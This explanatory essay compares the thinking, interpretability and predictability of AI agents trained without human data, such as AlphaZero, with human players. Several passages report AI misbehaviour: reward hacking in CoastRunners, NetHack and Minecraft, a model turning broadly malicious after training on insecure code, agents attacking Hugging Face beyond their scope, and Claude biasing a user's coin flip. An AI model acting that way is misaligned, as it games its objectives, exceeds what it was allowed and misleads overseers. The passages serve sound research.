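# How AI agents trained without human examples think, and how far they can be understood and predicted

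## What human-like, interpretable and predictable mean for an AI agent

AlphaZero is a game-playing program that the AI company DeepMind presented in 2017. DeepMind gave it the rules of chess, but no human games and no advice about what makes a position good. It started with random moves and improved by playing against itself. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) reports that after four hours of training it overtook Stockfish, the 2016 champion among chess programs. The fully trained version then played Stockfish 100 times, winning 28 games and drawing the other 72. These tests did not include human players, but chess programs had been getting further ahead of people since Deep Blue beat the world champion in 1997, so there is little doubt that AlphaZero beats every human player.

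A game-playing agent is human-like to the extent that it works through a position as a grandmaster does. It is interpretable if people can explain its moves, and predictable if they can say beforehand what it will do or how well it will play. People tend to confuse these properties, but knowing whether an agent has one often doesn't tell us whether it has the others.

### How AlphaZero learns

An agent is a system trained or built to observe and act in order to achieve some result. AlphaZero, for example, observes a board and moves pieces. An agent's policy is the rule that turns what it observes into probabilities over its possible actions. In most modern agents, a neural network supplies this rule. A neural network is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values, called parameters, arranged in layers. AlphaZero's network takes in the board position as a list of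 numbers, and each layer combines the numbers it receives and passes the results to the next. Researchers call these intermediate numbers activations, and most attempts to look inside a network start from them.

AlphaZero's network has the form (**p**, *v*) = *f*<sub>θ</sub>(*s*), where *s* is the position and θ stands for the parameters. The output **p** gives a probability for each move. The number *v* estimates the result of the game, with a win counted as +1, a draw as 0 and a loss as −1.

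The network does not choose moves alone. Before each move the program runs a Monte Carlo tree search, which simulates many continuations of the game. The search favours moves that the network rates as probable and promising and that it has not yet tried often. How often it visited each move yields a new set of probabilities, **π**, and the program picks its move from these. When the game is over, with actual result *z*, training adjusts θ to make the following quantity smaller:

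*l* = (*z* − *v*)² − **π**ᵀ log **p** + *c*‖θ‖²

The term (*z* − *v*)² is large when the network's predicted result was far from the actual one. The term −**π**ᵀ log **p** is large when the network gave little probability to the moves that the search favored, and *c*‖θ‖² penalizes large parameters. The adjusted network then guides the searches in the next games, which produce better targets for it to learn from. AlphaZero was trained for 700,000 such steps.

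This is reinforcement learning, or training by trial and error, in which actions that lead to reward become more likely. The reward is the result of the game, and the agent trains through self-play, with copies of it making the moves for both sides. An agent's objective is the quantity that training increases, which here is the expected result. Nothing in this objective favours a move because a person would have played it.

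Agents like AlphaZero use no human data. Genome and protein models learn from sequences that evolution produced, rather than from what people chose or wrote. A genome model may learn by predicting the next letter in stretches of DNA, and a protein model by filling in hidden amino acids. These models fit the definition of an agent poorly, because they predict and do not act, but they too can form concepts that no human taught them. Large language models are a mixed case. They begin by predicting the next word in huge quantities of human text, which is full of human concepts and habits of reasoning. Developers then train many of them further by reinforcement learning, for instance by rewarding correct answers to mathematical problems. This reward often depends only on whether the answer is right, regardless of how the model reached it.

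### What an agent can share with a person

In 1982 the neuroscientist David Marr proposed three levels for describing any system that processes information. *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (Ku, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) applies his scheme to AI and repeats one of his examples, the cash register. The computational level describes the problem the system solves. The register's problem is addition, because shoppers expect the same total whatever order their items are rung up in, and expectations like this one amount to the laws of arithmetic. The algorithmic level describes how the register adds, for example in decimal digits with carrying or in binary. The implementation level describes its physical parts, such as gears or transistors.

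Marr's levels are only loosely related. *From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026), a paper on AI consciousness, notes in its account of Marr that several algorithms can achieve the same goal. An agent may therefore solve the same problem as a person, and give the same answers, by a quite different method.

| | Grandmaster | Stockfish (2016) | AlphaZero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Problem | Win at chess | Win at chess | Win at chess |
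| Source of judgement about positions | Study and experience | Features that human experts devised, such as king safety and pawn structure | Self-play |
| Positions searched per second | Far fewer than either program | About 70 million | About 80,000 |
| Machinery | A brain | Conventional processors | Chips specialised for neural networks |

Silver and colleagues describe AlphaZero's selective search as "arguably a more 'human-like' approach", and it is more human-like than Stockfish's search. But McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2021) point out in *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* that neural-network engines still evaluate many more positions than a human player would consider. Stockfish's knowledge is also more human-like than AlphaZero's, since it judges positions by categories taken from human experts. Which program is more human-like therefore depends on whether we compare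 behaviour, errors, concepts, the algorithm, or the model of cause and effect that an agent relies on, and a match on one of these is weak evidence of a match on the others.

Researchers often use errors to infer which algorithm a system uses, because correct answers look alike however the system reached them. Ku and colleagues discuss an experiment in which researchers asked GPT-4, a language model from 2023, for the probabilities of related events. For any events A and B, the sum P(A) + P(B) − P(A and B) − P(A or B) must equal zero. The sums calculated from GPT-4's answers departed from zero systematically, in a pattern that resembles the one psychologists find in people. This resemblance does not establish a shared mechanism, because a model trained on human writing could have learned the pattern without having whatever produces it in people.

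### Superhuman performance

The word "superhuman" describes only how well a system performs, not whether its methods resemble ours or whether we can understand them. A pocket calculator is superhuman at arithmetic because it multiplies ten-digit numbers faster and more reliably than any person. Yet it uses the same arithmetic that children learn at school, and its designers can explain every digit it displays.

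*Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2025) lists three possible sources of superhuman ability: computing power, new ways of reasoning with knowledge that people already have, and knowledge that people lack. A calculator needs only the first. We cannot tell from AlphaZero's match results how much each source contributes, because a program could win by searching further with familiar ideas or by having better ideas.

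A system can also behave unlike people on tasks where it does worse than they do. Ku and colleagues report that when GPT-4 was asked to count the letters in a list, it was right 97% of the time if the answer was 30 but only 17% of the time if it was 29. They suggest this is probably because the number 30 appears more often in text, and GPT-4 was originally trained to predict text. A person who can count to 30 has no special trouble with 29.

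### What humans know and what machines know

Been Kim, an interpretability researcher at Google DeepMind, pictures human and machine knowledge as two overlapping circles. In the version that Schut and colleagues use, H contains humans' concepts and knowledge, and the abilities these make possible, and M contains the same for machines. H∩M is what both have, H−M is what only humans have, and M−H is what only machines have.

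The standard example from M−H is a move in the board game Go. In 2016 AlphaGo, an earlier DeepMind program, beat Lee Sedol, a Go world champion. Commentators found its 37th move in the second game very strange, and the move changed the course of the game. Kim placed it in M−H in a 2022 lecture, which AIhub's *#ICLR2022 invited talk round-up 2* (2022) summarises. In a later talk, *Alignment and Interpretability* (2023), Kim compared the gap between people and machines to one between two human cultures. A foreigner needs to learn a good deal about Korea to grasp the Korean word *jeong*, an affection that is never romantic and only grows with time. She expects the gap between people and machines to be wider, because machines do not share even such basics as having families and wanting to survive.

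AlphaZero never saw a human game, yet McGrath and colleagues could reconstruct many human chess concepts from its activations. They warn that their method shows correlation, not causation, so it doesn't establish whether the network uses these concepts. Still, the result suggests that some ideas come from the game itself and that any strong learner is likely to discover them.

In *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025) expect that concepts humans and AI seem to share will prove different when examined carefully. One of their examples is a single unit in a language model that researchers named the "sentiment neuron" because its activation tracked whether a text was positive or negative. The name suggests that the unit responds to what people mean by sentiment, but the evidence showed only a fair correlation on one collection of sentences.

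They also answer the objection that the circles will merge as models grow, since larger models have so far come closer to human abilities. They reply that the gap may have narrowed while machines were catching up, but it will widen again once machines overtake people. This is plausible for a field like chess. It is less clear that it holds everywhere, because a machine can far surpass people without a single new concept, as the calculator shows.

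AlphaGo, the best-known example of this picture, also shows some of its weaknesses. *Learning to Play* (2026) recounts that AlphaGo learned from databases of human games. It also trained by self-play, but its successor, AlphaGo Zero, was the first to learn from self-play alone. So a machine can start from human knowledge and still go beyond it. A surprising move also doesn't prove that there is a new concept behind it, since a long search with ordinary concepts can produce a move nobody expected. Hewitt and colleagues say only that AlphaGo "may have had" such a concept and that people have yet to understand it. Finally, H can grow. M−H contains what people do not know at present, which may be much more than what they could never learn. Schut and colleagues, for example, extracted concepts from AlphaZero and taught them to grandmasters.

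### Explaining and forecasting

Kim also suggests that unexpected machine behaviour is likely to come from M−H. Some of it surely does, but it has other sources too. A system can also be easy to explain but hard to predict, or the reverse.

A thermostat is easy to interpret and predict. It switches the heating on when the room is colder than the set temperature and off when the room is warm enough. Anyone who knows this rule can explain each switch and forecast that the room will stay near 20 °C. Predicting the minute when the heating will come on next Tuesday also requires knowing the weather, so the outcome is easier to forecast than the individual actions.

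This difference is extreme with a chess engine. If a club player plays AlphaZero, spectators can be almost certain that AlphaZero will win. They know it was trained to win and is far stronger than its opponent, so they don't need a theory of the network. Reliably predicting each of its moves is much harder, because a spectator who could do that could play the same moves and would be as strong as AlphaZero. Running a second copy of the program would give a good idea of the next move but wouldn't explain it.

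A chaotic system, by contrast, can be fully explained but not predicted far ahead. One example is the double pendulum, one pendulum hanging from the end of another, whose equations of motion physicists can write down in full. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, chaotic systems are deterministic but show sensitive dependence, meaning that a tiny difference at the start can grow into a large one later. While the error is still small, it grows roughly as δ(*t*) ≈ δ₀*e*<sup>λ*t*</sup>, where δ₀ is the initial measurement error and λ is the rate of growth. The time until the error reaches some intolerable size Δ is then about (1/λ) ln(Δ/δ₀). Because of the logarithm, measuring the start a thousand times more precisely extends this time by only about 6.9/λ.

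An opaque agent in a setting unlike its training can be impossible both to explain and to predict, because no one can tell which of its habits will carry over and its past successes came from other conditions. *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* (2023) gives the example of a delivery robot that fails to bring a parcel to its destination, and argues that whether anyone could have anticipated the failure matters more than explaining it afterwards. The paper also describes six hypothetical self-driving car systems, each with an average performance of 62.5%. One does worse on more winding roads, so a simple curve fitted to its record shows which trips to avoid, even to someone who doesn't know how the car's software works. Two of the others show no simple pattern.

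Examining a model's internals may still help predict its behaviour in situations the record doesn't cover. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) argues that a good interpretation should specify what a model would do under changed conditions, so that others have a chance to prove it wrong. *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* (2025) tried something similar, using models' internal structure on familiar inputs to predict which rule they would follow on unfamiliar ones. The structures did predict the rule, in some cases even when the model did not depend on them to carry it out. A feature inside a network can therefore help predict behaviour without causing it.

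## How training data and objectives shape an agent's methods

Like AlphaZero's training, most reinforcement learning gives no credit for resembling a person, and the reason lies in how the learning works. One of the simplest methods changes a policy's parameters θ after each attempt by

Δθ = α (*R* − *b*) ∇<sub>θ</sub> log π<sub>θ</sub>(*a*|*s*)

Here π<sub>θ</sub>(*a*|*s*) is the probability the policy gives action *a* in situation *s*, *R* is the reward that followed, *b* is the reward the agent usually gets, and α sets the size of the step. The gradient ∇<sub>θ</sub> gives the direction to move the parameters to make the action more probable. An action followed by more reward than usual becomes more likely, and one followed by less becomes less likely. Because the formula weights an action only by how its reward compares with the usual reward, it treats a textbook move and a move nobody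 has ever played the same way if they earn the same reward.

Human habits can still enter through the policy that training starts from. A language model begins reinforcement learning with a policy that it learned from human text, and developers often add a penalty for moving away from it. Training then tries to maximise

E<sub>π</sub>[*r*] − β Σ<sub>*y*</sub> π(*y*) log(π(*y*)/π<sub>ref</sub>(*y*))

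The first part is the average reward. The sum measures how far the new policy π has moved from the starting policy π<sub>ref</sub>, and β sets how heavily that movement is penalized. Setting the derivative for each strategy *y* to zero, with the probabilities required to add up to one, shows that the best policy is proportional to π<sub>ref</sub>(*y*) · exp(*r*(*y*)/β).

Suppose a model can use either of two strategies on a problem. The familiar strategy is common in human text, so it starts with probability 0.99, and it has an average reward of 0.9. The unfamiliar one starts with probability 0.01 and has an average reward of 1.0. At the optimum, the odds of the model using the unfamiliar strategy rather than the familiar one are (0.01/0.99) · exp(0.1/β).

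| Penalty β | Final share of the unfamiliar strategy |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2.7% |
| 0.05 | 6.9% |
| 0.02 | 60% |
| 0.01 | 99.6% |

With β = 0.1, the model stays almost as human-like as it was at the start, although a better strategy was available, but with β = 0.01 it almost completely abandons the human strategy. The change happens at about β = 0.022, so a modest adjustment to one training setting can determine whether the agent keeps the human strategy.

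These figures describe the optimum, and real training may stop well short of it. Reward can strengthen the unfamiliar strategy only when the model tries it, which at first happens once in a hundred attempts. If its starting probability were one in a million, β would have to fall below about 0.007 for it to become the more likely strategy, and the model might never try it. If both strategies earned the same reward, the odds would stay at 99 to 1 whatever β was. Human methods can therefore survive where no other method earns more reward, but only in an agent that started with them, which AlphaZero did not.

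### What people bring to a task

People have one body, a small working memory, a great deal of prior knowledge and a constant need to explain themselves to others, conditions that few agents share. Lange and Kording (2025), in *Causality in the human niche*, argue that human thinking about cause and effect is adapted to these conditions. A physicist could describe a breaking vase as kinetic energy turning into cracks that spread through countless molecules, but most people would say that the cat knocked it off the shelf. Their explanation names one cause and one effect, which suits a mind that can attend to only a few things at once. It is also easy to pass on and identifies who is to blame.

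A chess program that learns from self-play can hold thousands of positions in its search tree and doesn't have to explain them to anyone, so it probably doesn't divide up its world just as people do. But some of the conditions that Lange and Kording list do apply to it. They stress that people learn about causes by intervening, and a reinforcement learning agent also acts and observes the result. They also note that reinforcement learning can produce useful behaviour without any explicit internal model. Separate formal results address when an agent must learn a causal model. Lange and Kording's account is more useful for suggesting where agents and people may differ than for proving what produced human habits, because they often pair one habit with several conditions, and a good fit between the two doesn't show that either caused the other.

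Dubey, Agrawal and colleagues (2018) tested the effect of prior knowledge experimentally in *Investigating Human Priors for Playing Video Games*. They gave forty people a small platform game with no instructions, and these players finished it in just under a minute, using about 3,000 action inputs. Forty others played the same game with new textures that hid what the objects were, and needed two minutes and about 6,500 inputs. A reinforcement learning agent with a built-in reward for curiosity took about four million inputs on either version. The new textures made little difference to the agent because it had no prior knowledge of what a ladder or a fire was.

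The researchers then built a larger game in which the player must fetch a key and take it to a door. They had 120 people play each of several versions, all with the same shortest route and reward.

| Version of the game | Average minutes | Average deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 1.8 | 3.3 |
| Ladders need an unusual sequence of keys | 3.6 | 6 |
| Objects appear as plain blocks | 4.3 | 11.1 |
| Empty space looks like platforms and ladders | 4.7 | 10.7 |
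| Objects look misleading, such as enemies drawn as coins | 6.1 | 13.7 |
| Empty space is disguised and no two platforms or ladders match | 7.6 | 14.8 |
| Plain blocks hide among decoys | 7.7 | 20.2 |
| All these visual clues are missing | 20 | 40 |

In the original game, nearly everyone reached the key before the door. When both were plain blocks, only 42 of the 120 players did. Knowing what keys are for helps, but the decoys hurt performance more than the plain blocks did. So people seem to rely even more on general expectations that anything standing out from its background is worth visiting and that similar-looking things behave alike.

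The comparison with machines used one algorithm and only the small game, because the larger game was too hard for the reinforcement learning agents of the time. It also provides little evidence about language models, which can learn from text what keys and ladders do. But it shows that a task can be very different for a person and for an agent that starts with no prior knowledge, even when the rules and reward are the same.

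### When agents arrive at familiar methods

An agent facing the same problem as an animal can develop the same method, even with no human or animal data to copy. Wispinski, Stone and colleagues (2026), in *Primate-like perceptual decision making emerges through deep recurrent reinforcement learning*, used a standard test from neuroscience. Some dots on a screen drift left or right together while others move at random, and the agent must report the direction of the drift. Monkeys and people appear to solve this by evidence accumulation, adding up what they see from moment to moment until the total reaches a threshold. The agents earned +1 for a correct answer and lost 0.1 for answering outside the allowed period, with no reward for resembling an animal.

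The agents answered faster and more accurately when the motion was clear, as primates do. They also did better than 80.3%, the highest accuracy possible from a single moment of motion, so they must have combined information from several moments. About 73% of the units in one layer of the network built up activity at a rate that depended on the strength of the motion, much like neurons in a part of the monkey brain. The researchers could also detect changes of mind from the activations, and these changes corrected mistakes more often than they introduced them.

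To accumulate evidence, the agents needed both noise in their training data and recurrence, the connections that carry information from one moment to the next. Agents that trained only on motion without noise did not, on average, beat the single-moment limit, and agents without recurrence seemed to decide based on one extreme sample. This makes sense, because an agent has no reason to accumulate evidence if one glance is enough, and it can't do so without memory. The likeness is limited to one simple task and to four properties that the researchers chose in advance. These properties leave out finer details of the brain, such as how much the firing of neurons varies.

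A suitable environment can shape behaviour even without a reward. *What Happens When AI Isn’t Trained, But Evolves?* (John, 2026) describes simulated creatures whose neural networks changed only through random mutation when they reproduced. Where food lay far from water, creatures with better senses, such as a built-in compass, reliably evolved to travel between the two. In small worlds, useful behaviours like this sometimes appeared and then disappeared by chance.

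An agent may also resemble people only during one stage of its training. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a collection of 26 surprising episodes from AI research, reprints an interview in which David Silver, who led the work on AlphaGo, recalls an example. During its 40 days of self-play, AlphaGo Zero discovered the *joseki*, corner patterns that human players had refined over thousands of years. It later dropped some of them for patterns of its own, which professionals now study. A researcher who had examined it halfway through training might have concluded that playing Go well means playing as humans do.

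*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh et al., 2024) proposes a much broader kind of convergence, in which neural networks with different data and objectives approach a shared statistical model of the world, and larger models and more varied data and tasks push them towards it. The data can differ in form but reflect the same world, as a photograph of an apple and a sentence about it do. Researchers often measure this convergence by giving two networks the same items and comparing which items have the most similar activations in each. If a vision model places dogs near wolves, and a language model does the same with their descriptions, the two agree to that extent.

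*Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) calls the evidence for convergence overwhelming but says there is no consensus on what the networks are converging to. Other replies dispute how much the measurements show. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) cites Gröger and colleagues' *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026) to argue that some of the apparent agreement may come from chance correlations. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) reports that convergence weakens substantially as tests require closer agreement on the distances between items, although the networks still agree loosely on how items relate to each other.

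The hypothesis is also difficult to apply to agents that use no human data. Models trained on photographs and text may converge partly because people chose what to photograph and write about. *Disentangling Representations through Multi-task Learning* (2024) argues on theoretical grounds that the diversity of tasks is the main cause of convergence, but AlphaZero has only one task per game. *Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models* (2026) describes the hypothesis as largely unexplored for models that predict the effects of actions. Even if the hypothesis is right about large models of images and text, it may give little reason to expect a game-playing agent to have human concepts beyond those useful in the game.

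Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025) defend a more pessimistic idea, the fractured entangled representation hypothesis, in *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*. They compared small networks that draw almost identical pictures, such as a skull. One network came from Picbreeder, a website where visitors bred images by choosing the ones they liked. Another learned to reproduce that image by gradient descent, the usual method of adjusting a network's parameters in small steps. Changing a single parameter in the Picbreeder network could open the skull's mouth and leave the rest intact. Similar changes in the other network distorted the image in ways that matched no part of a face. The second network's representation is "fractured" because the network computes one regularity, such as the symmetry of the face, in separate pieces, and "entangled" because it mixes features that ought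 to be independent.

Drawing one skull is a much simpler task than running a language model, and it remains a conjecture that large models have the same defect. Human taste also guided the Picbreeder network's development. Still, the example refutes the assumption that two networks with the same output must be organised similarly inside.

### Strategies that satisfy only the score

Reward strengthens whatever behavior precedes it, including strategies that the designers never wanted. Researchers call this reward hacking. Dharna and colleagues' collection includes the case of an agent trained on the score in CoastRunners, a boat-racing game that gives points for hitting targets along the course. The agent found a lagoon where it could keep circling and hit three targets each time they reappeared. It repeatedly caught fire, crashed into other boats, and never finished the race, but on average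 it scored 20% more than human players.

Another agent had to find a character called the Oracle deep in the dungeons of the game NetHack. By watching it play, the researchers found that its 40% success rate, which had looked like a breakthrough, came from a flaw in the reward function, which checked only for the Oracle's symbol next to the agent. The agent stayed on the first level, where it killed and ate a yellow mould that causes hallucinations. This made monsters change their appearance at random until one beside the agent looked like the Oracle.

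These strategies look alien partly because of the objective the agent was given. A person paid by the point might well circle the lagoon too. Human players know that the aim of a race is to win, but nobody had built that knowledge into the agent or its reward. These cases were also selected for being surprising, so they show that such exploits happen but not how often.

In a third case from Dharna and colleagues, researchers at OpenAI trained an agent to imitate videos of people playing Minecraft, then used reinforcement learning to teach it harder tasks. A glitch let a player make an item appear in the inventory without crafting it. The item was useless, but the reward function counted it, so the agent learned to collect these items instead of the tools it needed to progress. A version that had imitated only the first few minutes of play, when people regularly craft simple tools, did not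 learn to do this. The researchers suspected that this version had a stronger habit of crafting properly. If so, training on human examples first protects against an exploit only when it makes the intended method likely enough, as the example with β would suggest.

### Imitation and experience in language models

People disagree about how far reinforcement learning has moved language models away from human ways of thinking, and about what will happen as developers do more of it.

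In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), David Silver and Richard Sutton predict that AI agents will learn mainly from their own interactions with the world, with rewards based on measurable results. They argue that an agent that only imitates human reasoning also inherits its errors. They also think it highly unlikely that human language is the best possible medium for thought, and expect agents to discover better ones. It is unclear whether people could still read such reasoning.

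The best evidence in "Welcome to the Era of Experience" is AlphaProof, a DeepMind system for proving mathematical theorems. It started with about a hundred thousand formal proofs written by people, then generated about a hundred million more using a proof-checking program. This shows that an agent can gain far more data from experience than from people, and that experience can make it much more capable. AlphaProof is weaker evidence of non-human thought, because it still works in a formal language designed by people, and its many new proofs may contain few new methods of proof. Mathematics also has a reliable checker, which many other fields lack.

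In *An Alien Mind*, Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, argues that because machine intelligence comes from a fundamentally different process than ours, we cannot assume that it follows human principles or generalises from them as people do. His most concrete evidence is the incident in which OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The agents kept to a boundary against manipulating people, but took other actions that were out of scope and contrary to the spirit of what they had learned elsewhere. They had apparently learned one prohibition without applying the reason behind it to similar cases.

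A different origin doesn't by itself imply a different result. The agents that watched moving dots had nothing like a monkey's history, yet they came to make decisions much as monkeys do. People, too, often keep one rule and break another that rests on the same principle. But Pachocki concludes only that we shouldn't take human-like generalisation for granted. He doesn't need to prove that the machines think differently, because one clear failure to generalise as expected is a good reason to test how they generalise instead of assuming it.

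Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), researchers at the AI company Anthropic, argue for a lasting human influence in *The Persona Selection Model*. To predict human text, a model must represent many kinds of people and characters, and they call these representations personas. On this view, later training mostly selects and refines one persona, the helpful Assistant that users talk to. To predict the system, one should therefore ask what sort of character would behave as training has taught it to.

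This explains why a language model that researchers trained to write insecure code also began to express a wish to harm people or take over the world. Writing insecure code has no obvious technical connection to such wishes, but a person who secretly sabotages code is more likely than others to be malicious. When the researchers changed the training requests to ask explicitly for insecure code, the broad malice did not appear, even though the model was learning to write the same code. Writing insecure code on request is not a sign of bad character. If training strengthened only the tendency to write such code, it would be hard to explain why the wording of the request matters so much.

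There is also evidence from inside the networks. Marks and colleagues cite work on OpenAI's GPT-4o that found an internal feature that became more active after training of this kind. The same feature responds to quotations from morally questionable characters in ordinary text. Turning the feature up or down strengthened or suppressed the bad behaviour, so the feature helps cause it. Marks and colleagues acknowledge that features left over from human text may be easier for people to recognise than features that arise later, in which case interpretability research would find personas more often than it should.

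One of their experiments is harder to fit into the simplest version of their view. They gave Claude Sonnet 4.5, an Anthropic model, an unfinished message in which a user flips a coin to decide between a task the model prefers and a very harmful one. The model continued the user's words with the result that led to its preferred task 88% of the time, and with the other result 1% of the time. Before its later training, the model usually showed no such preference. The model was writing the user's words, so the Assistant character's preferences had somehow affected text outside its own lines.

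A popular objection is that predicting people is not the same as being like them. *Won't LLMs be like the humans in the data they're trained on?*, an online supplement to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, describes an actress who learns to predict every drunk in a bar. She does not get drunk, and she would predict worse if she did. This is a good argument against treating the whole network as a person, but it has less force against the persona selection model, which attributes human traits to the character and not to the network that simulates it. An actress who always stays in character behaves as the character would, whatever else she is thinking. Prediction therefore depends on whether anything else in the network can override the character, which Marks and colleagues leave open.

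In *Why AI Systems Can't Help Developing Personalities* (Pillay, 2026), Murray Shanahan, a professor of AI at Imperial College London, says this account of the characters language models play may be too human-centric, since the models can also play mythical and non-human roles.

Much of this dispute is about how far training moves a model from its starting policy. The persona selection model should work best when a language model stays close to that policy, as it does with a high β or little further training. Silver and Sutton are describing agents that have come to learn mainly from experience. Pachocki, criticising approaches that rely on personas, argues that enough training on very hard objectives can teach a model to adapt its well-meaning thoughts to whatever achieves the goal. Marks and colleagues also think that much more training could produce goals that belong to no persona. Their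 impression, which they do not support with measurements, is that this had not happened by the end of 2025, even though developers had greatly increased such training that year. They say that agents like AlphaZero, which learn from scratch, already fall outside their model. They think language models might also fall outside it on tasks where human characters offer little guidance, such as interpreting genomic data or directly running hundreds of factories at once.

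## Comparing the behaviour of agents and people

An agent's training history is only indirect evidence of how human-like it is. Researchers can get more direct evidence by giving agents and people the same task and comparing what they do. They can count how often an agent makes the same choice as a person, check whether both make mistakes in the same cases, or track how each learns something new.

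### Choosing the same move

Chess suits the first comparison because websites have recorded hundreds of millions of games between people, along with a rating of each player's skill. For *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior*, McIlroy-Young, Kleinberg and colleagues (2020) sorted games from the website Lichess into nine bands by the players' ratings, from 1100 to 1900. They left out the first moves of each game, which many players know by heart, and any moves made with less than 30 seconds left. That left about 500,000 positions in each band. A program's move-matching accuracy is the share of positions in which it picks the move the person played.

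| Program | How it chooses a move | Best accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Stockfish | Rules from human experts, plus search | 41.1% |
| Leela Chess Zero | Network trained by self-play, plus search | 46.0% |
| Maia | Network trained on human games, no search | 52.9% |

Leela Chess Zero is an open-source implementation of AlphaZero. Maia's network is based on the same design, but the researchers trained it to predict the next move in human games. They trained a separate version for each rating band on 12 million games. Searching ahead makes a chess program play better, but it lowered Maia's accuracy at predicting human moves by 5 to 10 percentage points.

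Each version of Maia was best at predicting the moves of players near the level it had learned from. The other programs showed no such pattern, even when weakened. The usual way to make a chess program beatable is to limit how many moves ahead it searches, but this did not make Stockfish play like a weaker person. Among versions of Stockfish, the strongest generally predicted weak players' moves best. One version of Leela matched 40% of moves whether the players were rated 1100, 1500 or 1900. So a weakened program may lose about as often as a beginner while playing differently from one.

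Leela's best result is only seven points below Maia's, although Leela never saw a human game. This is weaker evidence of human-like thinking than it seems, because two players will often choose the same move just because they both want to win. Many positions have one obviously good move, such as recapturing a piece, and all the programs matched people more often in those positions.

People choose different moves in the same position, so Maia's move-matching accuracy of 52.9% does not mean that it plays like a person only half the time. Suppose that 60% of players choose one move in a position and 40% choose another. A program that always plays the popular move will score 60%. A player drawn from the same group would match another player only 0.6² + 0.4² = 52% of the time, so the program scores higher than a person would because its play is less varied. *Toward Modeling Player-Specific Chess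 Behaviors* (2026) criticises move-matching accuracy on these grounds.

*UniMaia* (2026) also reports the average probability that a model gives to the human's move. In the example, this too is highest for a model that puts all its probability on the popular move. The average logarithm of the probability is a better test, since it is highest when the model's probabilities equal the frequencies with which players choose each move. *Chessformer* (2026) describes how research has moved from imitating players of a given rating to predicting the moves of one particular player.

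### Making the same mistakes

Errors are more informative than good moves. In *Beyond accuracy*, Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020) introduced a measure called error consistency, which tests whether two observers get the same items right and the same items wrong. Two observers with accuracies *p*₁ and *p*₂ will agree on some items by chance, either because both are right or because both are wrong:

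expected agreement = *p*₁*p*₂ + (1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂)

Error consistency, written κ, measures how far they go beyond this:

κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Suppose two observers each classify 90% of images correctly. By chance they would agree on 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82% of them. If they actually agree on 90%, κ is (0.90 − 0.82)/(1 − 0.82), or about 0.44. Out of 100 images, each observer gets ten wrong, and they share five of those mistakes, whereas chance would produce one. κ is 1 when the observers always succeed and fail together, and 0 when they agree only as often as chance predicts. In *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency*, Klein, Meven and colleagues (2025) show that for two equally accurate observers, κ is the share of answers that one would have to copy from the other, while answering independently the rest of the time, to produce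 the same agreement.

Geirhos and colleagues used κ to compare people with image-recognition networks. These networks are not agents in the full sense, but κ works for anything whose answers can be right or wrong. In one set of images, each combined the shape of one object with the texture of another. People saw each image for a fifth of a second and chose one of 16 categories. The average κ between two people was 0.331, while between a person and ResNet-50, a standard network, it was 0.068. CORnet-S, which its designers modelled on the primate visual system, had a κ of 0.066 with people and 0.711 with ResNet-50, so its pattern of errors was much closer to the other network's than to people's.

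A high κ would not have proved that the networks worked like people. Geirhos and colleagues regard similar errors as necessary but not sufficient for a similar method.

A low κ can also be misleading if the observers differ in accuracy. In a test with silhouettes, people were right 75% of the time on average and the networks 54%. A person and a network with those scores can agree on at most 79% of images, which limits κ to about 0.56 even if the network fails on every image that the person fails on. *Quantifying task-relevant representational similarity using decision variable correlation* (2025) attributes part of the low κ between people and networks to differences in accuracy. The problem is worst for superhuman agents. If an agent never makes a mistake, κ is zero however the agent reaches its answers, so κ can't be used to compare it with people.

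Klein and colleagues also found that estimates of κ are noisy. Even with 400 images, the 95% confidence interval is about 0.2 wide, roughly as large as the difference that earlier work found between people and machines. When they reanalysed two well-known benchmarks, the overall gap between people and networks held up, but many of the differences between networks did not. They recommend using images that people get right half the time, because κ can then be interpreted as the share of copied answers even when the networks' accuracies differ.

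Image-recognition networks have become much more accurate since 2020, but this hasn't made them steadily more human-like. *Better artificial intelligence does not mean better models of biology* (Linsley, Feng and Serre, 2025) examined hundreds of networks using two measures other than κ: how well a network's activations predicted the activity of neurons in a monkey's visual cortex, and how closely the parts of a picture it relied on matched the parts that volunteers thought mattered for recognising the object. Both rose with accuracy at first and then fell. EVA-02, a 2023 network that recognises objects more accurately than people, predicted the activity of the monkey neurons only as well as a network from 2019. Some accurate networks relied on backgrounds or watermarks that people would ignore.

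Linsley and colleagues also cite studies in which networks' errors became more like people's as their accuracy improved. A network may therefore make human-like errors while relying on different parts of the image from those people use, and comparing only their errors would miss this difference.

Training can make networks more human-like. Linsley and colleagues did this by rewarding networks for using the parts of a picture that people use. *Aligning Machine and Human Visual Representations across Abstraction Levels* (Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues, *Nature*, 2025) describes networks trained with human judgements about which images are similar. These networks became more like people and also performed better on images unlike those in their training, so making a network more human-like need not reduce its performance. But both methods add human data, so they are not evidence that an agent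 trained without any would become more human-like.

### Learning an unfamiliar game

A fully trained agent may have had more practice than a person could get in a lifetime. Comparing how people and agents learn a new game partly avoids this problem, though prior knowledge still matters, as the platform game with disguised objects showed.

*Learn2Play Bench* (Li, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) presents 20 text games with hidden rules, some of which contradict common sense. In one game, stealing a colleague's lunch helps the player get promoted, but working hard does not. Between 21 and 30 students played each game, and so did a range of agents built on language models. Players had five or ten attempts at a game. The agents' parameters stayed fixed, so the agents could improve only by using records of their earlier attempts.

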